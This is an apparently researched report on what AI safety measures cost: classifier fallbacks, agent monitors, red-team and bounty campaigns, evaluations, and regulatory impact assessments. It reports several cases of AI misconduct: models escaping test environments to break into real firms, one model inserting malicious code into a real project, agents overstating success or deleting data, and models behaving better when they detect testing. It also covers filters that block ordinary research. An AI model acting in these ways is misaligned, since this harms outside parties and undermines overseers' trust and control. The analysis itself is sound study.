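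Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attempted the same test, so comparing them avoids the problem of unequal tasks. Paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on unrelated tasks. If so, the safeguards made Fable fail about 8 percent of the tasks that Mythos could solve. But chance may explain some of the gap. On a related science test, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. If the error on Terminal-Bench is similar, two identical systems could easily differ by 5.1 points.

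Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Fable still ranked first overall. The 8 percent is higher than Anthropic's 5 percent, but it is a share of test tasks rather than customer sessions, and testers deliberately include difficult science questions.

Fallbacks create their own security problem. Paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A less capable model gives attackers less help, but a developer that relies on fallbacks must also pay to protect that model.

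### Thirty days of stored data

Anthropic also introduced its 30-day storage rule at the June launch. The company wanted the records to help it catch misuse spread over many requests, detect new jailbreaks, and find false positives. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

Almost immediately after Fable 5's release, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the questions. The foundation keeps some of its questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Customers and researchers therefore lost one independent measurement of the model, and counts of blocked requests do not include this cost.

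Businesses had further reasons to object. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the market research firm Forrester, points out that Anthropic can keep some data for longer than 30 days. It also notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, which led customers to associate safety monitoring with possible government access. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the September changes as a response to customer objections.

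Those changes move some of the work of human review from Anthropic to its customers. Under the new system, which Anthropic developed with more than 100 of them, a business that stores its own records also carries out any human review by default, which gives it more privacy but more work.

Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention. This removes their privacy burden, but Anthropic has also given up the stored records it wanted for catching slow or complex attacks. As with the coke-oven rule that many plants did not fully follow, the burden has fallen partly because Anthropic is doing less of the safety measure.

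Anthropic announced the 30-day rule, so it accepted from the start that its customers would lose some privacy. It retreated within three months, which suggests it expected less resistance than it met. Outsiders cannot tell how large any underestimate was without a forecast of how many customers would stay away.

### Was waiting the more expensive choice?

Anthropic defends the broad biology filter by comparing it with delaying the release by weeks or months. Later events roughly support that estimate. The improved filter for everyday biology questions arrived about eight weeks after launch, and Fable was still unsuitable for professional biology research in November, five months after launch. The delay might have been longer than these dates suggest, because without a release Anthropic would have had no live traffic or complaints to learn from.

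An early release could be better for most users. Suppose that all sessions are equally valuable and that a flagged session gets no benefit from Fable. If the model had been held back for the 58 days until the August update, users would have lost 58 days of benefit. With an early release and 5 percent of sessions flagged, they lose the equivalent of 0.05 × 58, or 2.9 days. If the 19-day suspension also counts as a loss from early release, the total is 19 + 0.05 × 39, or about 21 days.

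Biologists gained least from the early release, but most were probably no worse off than if Anthropic had waited. In June, Fable sent their biology questions to Opus 4.8, the model they would have been using anyway. The exceptions include people whose sessions stopped mid-task or who paid for blocked requests. This comparison also leaves out misuse, which was Anthropic's reason for the filter. In testing, the company had found that Fable could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon.

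The critics' case is stronger when the comparison is with a narrower filter at launch. Lee's rerouted tasks were ordinary defensive work, and Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy". Several weeks of rewriting later removed most of the biology fallbacks, so starting that work earlier or briefly delaying the release might have avoided much of the cost. A few more weeks might not have been enough, though, because Anthropic may have needed evidence from real use to see which exemptions were safe.

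Anthropic largely anticipated and accepted the false positives in biology. It predicted that the filter would block many harmless requests and frustrate users, and the filter did both. Anthropic's timetable for easing the restriction looks less accurate. In June it expected some biomedical researchers to gain access to Mythos 5's biology abilities "in the coming weeks". On 1 September, twelve weeks later, it reported that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for Mythos 5.1 and expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon.

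## What monitoring AI agents costs in use

The filters on Fable 5 check requests and answers. An agent also runs commands, edits files and sends messages, sometimes for hours, and a harmless request can end with the agent deleting the wrong database. Developers therefore run monitors that check whether an agent is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI has published some figures on what this monitoring costs.

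### What a monitor reads and what drives the bill

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes one such monitor. The monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). If it detects a potentially serious problem, such as an unauthorised transfer of sensitive data, it can pause or end the conversation.

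The computing bill depends heavily on the length of the record. A monitor that reads a 50,000-token record once, at the end, processes 50,000 tokens. If the agent produces that record in 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything so far after every step, the monitor processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1.275 million tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Developers can avoid much of this rereading by storing the monitor's intermediate results.

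The choice of monitoring model matters as much. To test how easily Astra can be monitored, OpenAI used Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high reasoning setting. Small specialised models are far cheaper. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists OpenAI's small safety model *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* at 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. A developer can also use a cascade to limit what an expensive monitor reads.

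Checking an action before it happens delays the agent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands before they run. If each check took two seconds, 200 checks would delay the agent by nearly seven minutes. Astra's monitor avoids this delay by running alongside the agent. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a harmful action may be complete before the monitor detects it, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

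A monitor that doesn't have to respond immediately may also be cheaper to run, because it can process records in batches. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) measured a small language model on an Nvidia B300 chip. As the number of simultaneous users rose from 1 to 16, the energy per token fell from 994 to 347 millijoules, while each user waited three times as long for a token. The measurements cover only token generation, so the saving applies more to the reasoning a monitor writes than to the records it reads.

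### OpenAI's figures, from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. Staff can change the policy without retraining the model, but the model has to reason about each item, which takes time and compute. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total compute. OpenAI limits this use by having small classifiers select what the tool reads. The company often launches a new model with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of the tool, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so launch figures may overstate the compute needed in the long run.

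In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Until then, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run that used tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as Sol, and to all internal tool use by Astra. It estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitored, but said the overhead varied substantially between workloads.

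The 16 and 20 percent figures use different denominators. If "total compute" in the 2025 figure includes the safety reasoning itself, then safety used 16 units of compute for every 84 used by everything else, an overhead of about 19 percent. This is probably close to 20 percent only by coincidence, because the 16 percent figure is a maximum for checks on launched products, while the 20 percent figure is an estimate for agents in OpenAI's own research.

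The 20 percent applies only to the inference OpenAI monitors, so the increase in its total computing bill depends on the share monitored. Monitoring 30 percent of its inference would raise the total by 6 percent, and monitoring 80 percent would raise it by 16 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the share. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

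Expanding the monitoring also took time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it extended the monitors and secured its research systems. It delayed its largest training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI was also isolating its networks and strengthening its alignment training during this period, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to monitoring.

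In September, OpenAI put a similar monitor on customers' tool-using Astra traffic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost as "significant" but gives no percentage. The system card repeats the phrase, and its account of how the monitor works gives no percentage either.

OpenAI based the external monitor on the internal one, so the internal figure of 20 percent is the natural starting point for forecasting the external cost, though it could be far from the actual cost. Customers' tasks differ from research runs in length and content, and OpenAI had already found large differences between its own workloads. The promise not to charge customers concerned the internal system, so it does not settle who pays for the external one.

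### When reviewers cost more than computing

Suppose customers run ten million agent sessions a year, each with a record of 50,000 tokens. The agent costs an average of 5 dollars per million tokens and the monitor costs 1 dollar. Running the agent costs 25 cents a session, or 2.5 million dollars a year. A monitor that reads every token once costs 5 cents a session, or 500,000 dollars a year, which is a 20 percent overhead. If it reads only a tenth of the sessions, it costs 50,000 dollars a year and the overhead falls to 2 percent.

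Suppose that one session in a thousand would raise an alert if the monitor read it, and a reviewer paid 80 dollars an hour spends 15 minutes on each alert. Each review then costs 20 dollars.

| What the monitor reads | Computing | Alerts | Staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session | $500,000 | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| A random tenth | $50,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| The most suspicious tenth | $50,000 | 10,000 | $200,000 |
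| Every session, with a small monitor at OpenRouter's price | $40,500 | 10,000 | $200,000 |

The third row assumes that a nearly free first check picks out every session that would have raised an alert. The computing bill falls by 90 percent and the staff bill stays the same, so staff now cost four times as much as computing. Checking a random sample of sessions keeps both bills low but misses nine alerts in ten. The last row assumes that the small monitor writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per session and is as accurate as the larger one. If it is less accurate and raises alerts in more than about 0.33 percent of sessions, the extra reviews cost more than the cheaper model saves.

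Staff cost more than computing whenever

$$a \times h > s \times m,$$

where *a* is the number of alerts per session, *h* is the cost of reviewing one, *s* is the share of sessions the monitor reads and *m* is its cost per session read. With 10,000 alerts, the balance tips at 50 dollars per review if the monitor reads everything, which is about 38 minutes of work. If it reads the most suspicious tenth, the balance tips at 5 dollars, or less than four minutes.

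Serious alerts can take longer to review. When OpenAI's internal monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If one person from each team spent the full half hour, the review would cost $120 at the same hourly rate. Ten thousand of these reviews would cost $1.2 million, more than twice the computing bill for reading every session.

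Keeping reviewers ready to respond costs money even when there are no alerts. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would cost about $700,000 a year at $80 an hour. Staff who are on call while doing other work would cost less. This cost is mostly fixed, and a forecast that multiplies the number of alerts by the minutes spent on each one leaves it out.

The cost of staff depends mostly on which flags people review. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and had a monitor grade the model's behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. According to the OpenAI system card, 0.063 percent of tasks received a flag of severity 3 or higher, which covers conduct such as deleting cloud data without approval. Another 13.62 percent received a flag of severity 1 or 2, often for overstating confidence or success. At those rates, reviewing only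 the flags of severity 3 or higher in ten million sessions would cost about 125,000 dollars, while reviewing every flag would cost 27 million dollars, eleven times as much as running the agents. The replay covered only the last turn of each task, so whole sessions could produce more flags.

Customers do part of the human review. The OpenAI guide tells businesses to halt further actions after the monitor stops a conversation, keep their records, and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. Customers using OpenAI's API generally cannot resume a stopped conversation. Those who have chosen to have no data stored may receive an alert without an explanation, which probably slows the investigation.

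Before the launch, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* that the checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A count of stopped conversations would understate the loss, because a false alarm five hours into a six-hour task wastes far more time than one blocked question.

### The price of readable reasoning

Monitors catch more when they can read the agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors given only the chain of thought did significantly better than monitors given only actions and final answers, and that monitors given all of these did better still. Keeping the reasoning readable can require the agent to use more computing or perform worse, and the monitor's budget doesn't include either effect.

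According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons only briefly, and it is easier to monitor but needs more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax, which resembles Leike's measure of the alignment tax. For example, if the smaller model cost a third as much per token but wrote four times as many tokens, the tax would be 33 percent.

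Commercial pressure favours shorter reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that Astra achieved better results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and that its estimated cost per task was lower than earlier models' despite a higher price per token. But its chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than Sol's. The OpenAI system card attributes this mostly to shorter, less informative reasoning, and finds that the gap narrows when Astra reasons at greater length. A monitor can read the shorter reasoning at lower cost, but having Astra reason at greater length to recover the lost information would reduce the savings.

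Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which reduces the computing needed for each prompt but leaves part of the model's reasoning outside ordinary language. A developer that insisted on fully readable reasoning would give up that saving, an opportunity cost that a budget for safety work would probably not show.

Readable reasoning does not always lower performance, so the tax measured on one model is a poor guide to the tax on another. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between how capable models were and how easily a monitor could follow their reasoning. In one four-billion-parameter model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in programming. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following tasks, but its performance fell substantially.

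### Why these forecasts miss

Agents are taking on longer tasks. If the average record in the example grew from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, reading every session would cost 2 million dollars instead of 500,000. The cost of running the agent would also quadruple, so the overhead would still be 20 percent. A forecast stated as a percentage would therefore look accurate even though the budget in dollars was too low by a factor of four. Staff costs would probably also rise, since a longer run contains more actions that could raise an alert.

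Alert rates also change from model to model. On the same 54,218 tasks, Sol received 73 flags of severity 3 or higher, and the newer model, Astra, received 34. A staffing plan based on Sol would have been more than twice as large as Astra needed. Astra's rate is also imprecise, because chance could plausibly have produced anywhere from about 24 to 47 flags, equivalent to 4,300 to 8,800 alerts in ten million sessions. Although Astra was flagged less often overall, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

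Some of the drop in flags may come from the monitor having less to read, since OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Astra also behaved better than Sol in other tests in the system card, so having less to read is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But a company that cut its review staff in proportion to the drop in flags could be left with too few reviewers.

Each new model can also require work on the monitor. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers, which read a model's internal signals, separately for every model. A more capable agent may also need a more capable monitor. If the monitor in the example cost two fifths as much per token as the agent, instead of one fifth, the overhead would double to 40 percent.

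Better hardware could lower the cost. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company designs chips for small models, estimate that its chip would return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than the B300. The company has not yet manufactured the chip, so a budget that relied on it could be too low, as the renewable fuel forecast was.

OpenAI's expectations about readable reasoning have already changed. Its earlier study found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Astra's system card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability and warns that similar declines in future models would leave the company much less confident in its current monitors. OpenAI is now investigating methods that depend less on the chain of thought, so the 20 percent estimate may be for a monitoring system that it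 will have to replace.

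## What red-teaming and evaluation suites cost

Red-teaming and evaluation happen in rounds, often before a release, whereas a monitor costs money for as long as customers use the model. Each round uses computing, staff, outside testers and time. Most published figures for this work are actual costs, with no earlier forecast to compare them with. The exceptions include a cost estimate for a test that researchers then cancelled, an estimate of how long a set of test runs should take, and the success rates that planners of a biology trial expected.

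### Running the models

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton University, compares AI agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of about $46,000 for 242 evaluations, each of one agent on one benchmark. The second total is a later count of the same project's spending, so it does not confirm the first, although *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, calls it an independent reproduction.

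These averages are a poor basis for a forecast. Evaluating one agent cost 13 dollars on average on the cheapest benchmark and over 450 dollars on the most expensive. The bill also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost 171 dollars and another cost 1,577, although the cheaper one scored two percentage points higher. The Hugging Face article collects prices for a wider range of tests:

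| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

These benchmarks measure general ability, but a test of an agent's dangerous abilities incurs the same kinds of cost.

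Kapoor and colleagues made one forecast, that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark would cost about 20,000 dollars, and they left the test out for that reason. The estimate is plausible. The 1,577-dollar run used Claude Sonnet 4, and Opus cost five times as much per token, so a similar run would have cost about 7,900 dollars. The team tested Opus at two reasoning settings on other benchmarks, and doing the same here would have cost about 15,800 dollars with one scaffold. But nobody can check the forecast, because the team never ran the test. Records of actual costs will tend to leave out the tests that looked most expensive, including any whose forecasts were far too high.

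The team also paid for results it could not use, because it discovered only after finishing the runs that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.

A single run of each task gives a noisy result, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000. Researchers can shrink question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. According to the Hugging Face article, the cost of agent tests could be cut by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, so the eight runs would still cost at least $91,000.

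Harder tasks also use more computing. The Decoder describes a test in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, let six models spend up to $10,000 trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Even if the six models shared that limit, this single task could cost a quarter as much as the whole leaderboard.

### The people behind the tests

Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it. Setting up nine would take about 360 hours, or $28,800 at the $80 an hour assumed earlier for reviewers. A budget that covers only model usage would omit this labor cost.

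Human baselines can cost much more. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it, so it pays contractors to attempt the same tasks as the models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts. The bonuses METR paid for success and speed probably increased the number of failed attempts per usable result, because they gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for one that would pay better.

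In a small comparison on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An organisation that timed its own staff to forecast contractors' hours could greatly underestimate unit costs, at least for work that depends on knowing the software.

One pass by an AI agent through RE-Bench, a METR suite of seven research tasks, needs at most 840 dollars of computing, not counting the model's own fees. The human baseline consisted of 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. It would cost about 85,000 dollars if every attempt took the full eight hours and participants earned 150 dollars an hour, the rate METR assumed in the test that The Decoder describes.

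The cost of timing people on evaluation tasks grows with the length of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite. Only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. At 150 dollars an hour, one eight-hour attempt at each of the other 26 would cost 31,200 dollars. People often fail more than half their attempts at long tasks, so getting one success on each could easily cost twice that.

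Spending less on human baselines makes the results less precise. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly changes the rate at which they double. A developer that only wants to follow the trend could therefore manage with fewer baselines than one that has set a safety rule at a particular horizon.

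Grading is another cost. Running an agent on PaperBench costs about $8,000 in model fees, and grading the results with a small AI model adds $1,320. Grading with a larger model would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent. People still have to check some results. At METR, for example, several reviewers examine runs in which a model may have cheated.

Such checks are one reason an evaluation takes longer than its computing time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 test runs should in theory take a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force restarts. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, including setting up the model and reviewing the runs. Because the two figures cover different work, the gap between them does not measure METR's forecasting error. But a developer that scheduled its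 release around the one-day figure would be about a week late or more.

### A trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks can't show how much a model helps a real person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked on laboratory tasks related to making a virus in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

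The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. The trial also took four people more than a year. The post gives the final cost but not the original budget, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trial went over budget. The researcher argues that skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, and that most of the cost is fixed, so testing an additional AI model would add little to it.

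The planners did publish a forecast that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 percent (five people) and 5.2 percent (four people). Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute had predicted 12 and 27 percent, closer but still much too high.

This error made the evidence more expensive. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a trial needs roughly

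$$n = 8.57 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people in each group. The planners' rates give 72, close to the 75 they aimed for. Now suppose that AI help multiplied success by the same factor they expected, about 2.15, but from a starting rate of 6.6 percent. The trial would then have needed about 270 people in each group, more than three times as many. A forecast can get the bill exactly right and still greatly overestimate what the money will buy.

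The participants did much better than expected, however, at growing cells, which the planners had thought would require hands-on teaching. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate success rates, which would add to the cost before the main trial begins.

### The rising price of one more finding

Red-teaming's output is measured differently, by the weaknesses that attackers find. Anthropic hired outside attackers through a bounty programme to test the four classifier systems described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious finding if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts. The ranges are 95 percent intervals if findings occur independently and at a constant rate.

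| System | Attempts | Serious findings | Attempts per finding | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000–100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000–930,000 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000–350,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000–7.8 million |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a finding takes 1/*p* attempts on average. A defence that halves *p* therefore doubles the average number of attempts per finding. Developers also fix the weaknesses that attackers report, so the remaining ones tend to be harder to find. Eventually a campaign may find nothing, and that result is hard to interpret. If the true rate for the last system were one in 198,000, an identical campaign would find nothing 37 percent of the time.

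With so few findings, even the improvement from the first system to the last is uncertain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, but about 12 percent of the time they would have produced one or none by chance.

A forecast for the last campaign would have been just as imprecise. The cascade's rate implied 1.7 findings, and any number from zero to four would have been unsurprising. Anthropic would need about 60 findings to estimate the rate to within 25 percent, the margin Harrington and colleagues used to judge regulators' forecasts. At the last system's rate, 60 findings would take about 12 million attempts and more than 100,000 hours of work.

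The last campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours. The one serious finding took 30 hours, so a budget based on the successful attacker's time would have left out 98 percent of the effort. At 80 dollars an hour, the full campaign would cost about 139,000 dollars, about four times the programme's top reward of 35,000. In a bounty programme, people who search for a long time and find little do part of this work for little or no pay. Cunningham and colleagues report the top rewards but not the total paid, and they do not forecast the cost or the number of findings.

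Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and stopped charging their attempts against a limited credit. Attackers may have been more careless when attempts were free, which would raise the number of attempts per finding even if the defence were no better. The sample questions probably lowered that number.

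A bounty programme can also miss what more determined attackers would find. No participant's attack on the cascade drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found attacks that worked across the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer that wants protection against attackers this capable also has to pay for testing by similar experts.

### How long a test stays useful

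A test becomes saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or show an upper limit on their abilities. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already describes the new suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning that the suite gives unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours.

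If a suite costs *B* to build and is useful for *L* years, and a developer tests *N* models a year at a cost of *r* each, then

$$\text{cost per year} = \frac{B}{L} + N r.$$

METR estimates that a well-known test of virology knowledge cost 400,000 dollars to build. That is 200,000 dollars a year if the test stays useful for two years, but an annual rate of 800,000 dollars if it lasts only six months. Testing ten models at 800 dollars each, roughly the median price of running one agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks, would add only 8,000 dollars. Misjudging how long the test stays useful would therefore distort a cost estimate far more than misjudging the price of running it.

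The same calculation makes the biology trial look less expensive. LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost 2.9 million dollars. If models beat it within six months, that works out to 5.8 million dollars a year, compared with 3.8 million for two trials a year at 1.9 million each. Developers can still run a beaten benchmark on new models, but it no longer helps them show that a model knows less than an expert. Trials become dated too, since four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running.

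A trial's design can also stop working. METR had measured how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing their work with and without AI. In a later round, some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. The results probably understated the speedup, and METR now considers the design unreliable.

METR's *Progress Report* notes that AI systems can typically detect when they are being tested, and that they behave better in tests. A good result may therefore reveal little about behaviour in ordinary use. METR suggests building highly realistic simulations but is unsure whether this is feasible. A developer that budgeted for a simple test might have to pay for a convincing imitation of a company's computer systems, and replace it when models learned to recognise that too.

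Designing tests still requires people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

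### Harm to people outside the test

A realistic test can affect people who never agreed to take part. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do.

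Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer rejected the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

The incident still cost money and time. The developer had to deal with the attack without having agreed to. AISI looked for similar behaviour in about 40,000 records of past tests, which contained nearly four million messages. It is also adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests, which will make each test more expensive.

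Working out what went wrong also takes staff time. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the software project. Anthropic said it also planned to assess the model's conduct in the test. Internet access can make a test more convincing, but it exposes outsiders to the model's mistakes.

Companies' own tests have also caused harm. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in an outside firm's test environment connected them to the internet. Anthropic arranged for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

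In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other firms. The investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

For a company with sales of 10 billion dollars a year, the largest such fine would be 300 million dollars. If its testing had a 1 percent chance each year of leading to that fine, the expected cost would be 3 million dollars a year, more than the whole biology trial. The 1 percent is an assumption, because too few incidents have occurred to estimate the probability well. But a budget based on the bills for past tests that went smoothly would put this cost at zero.

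## Official cost forecasts for AI laws

A law can require companies to carry out testing, record-keeping and human oversight that were previously voluntary. Governments often forecast the cost of these requirements in an impact assessment. California requires a full assessment for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Impact Statement*.

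### How an impact assessment prices a rule

The people who write an assessment list the tasks that a rule requires and estimate how long each will take. If *N* businesses each spend *h* hours at an hourly wage *w*, and pay *s* for outside services such as auditors, then

$$\text{first-year cost} = N \times (h w + s).$$

Later years are usually cheaper than the first, because businesses have learned the rules and set up procedures. If each later year costs a fraction *k* of the first, ten years cost 1 + 9*k* times as much as the first year.

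One of California's privacy rules, for example, requires businesses to assess the risks of using personal data in certain ways, such as selling it or letting software make important decisions about people. The state's privacy agency hired economists to forecast the cost, and Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) published the result in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. Rinehart (2025) sets out their calculation in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that each business would need 120 hours. They multiplied this by an hourly wage of $56.40, the average for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, to get a first-year cost of $6,768 per business.

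The economists estimated that the state's privacy law covered 52,326 businesses, but they did not know how many of those would need to assess their risks. They calculated three scenarios:

| Share of businesses affected | Number | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

The cost per business is the same in every row, so the fourfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about how many businesses are affected. The economists then averaged the three totals to get $207 million, which is equivalent to assuming that 58 percent of businesses are affected. Rinehart objects to this averaging and thinks the headline figure should assume that every covered business has to comply.

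The economists expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, which puts the ten-year total between $486 million and $766 million. If each later year cost as much as the first, the total would be $2.07 billion. An error in the estimate for later years can therefore change the ten-year total more than an error in the first-year estimate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft placed its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a place at a school. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), consultants hired by the Commission, estimated that meeting these requirements would cost €29,277 for a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17 percent of the development cost.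 The estimate consisted of €10,977 for 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, and €18,300 for security testing, extra software or data, and a fifth of a full-time employee.

The hours came from a German government table of standard times for office tasks, and the consultants checked their estimates with companies in workshops. Some of the inputs look low. The consultants list penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses, at €5,000 to €10,000, and 30 hours of red-teaming and similar services at €200 an hour, or €6,000. Their total includes only €5,000 for security testing, so a company that needed both would pay at least €6,000 more than forecast. They also left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants because these vary so much between companies.

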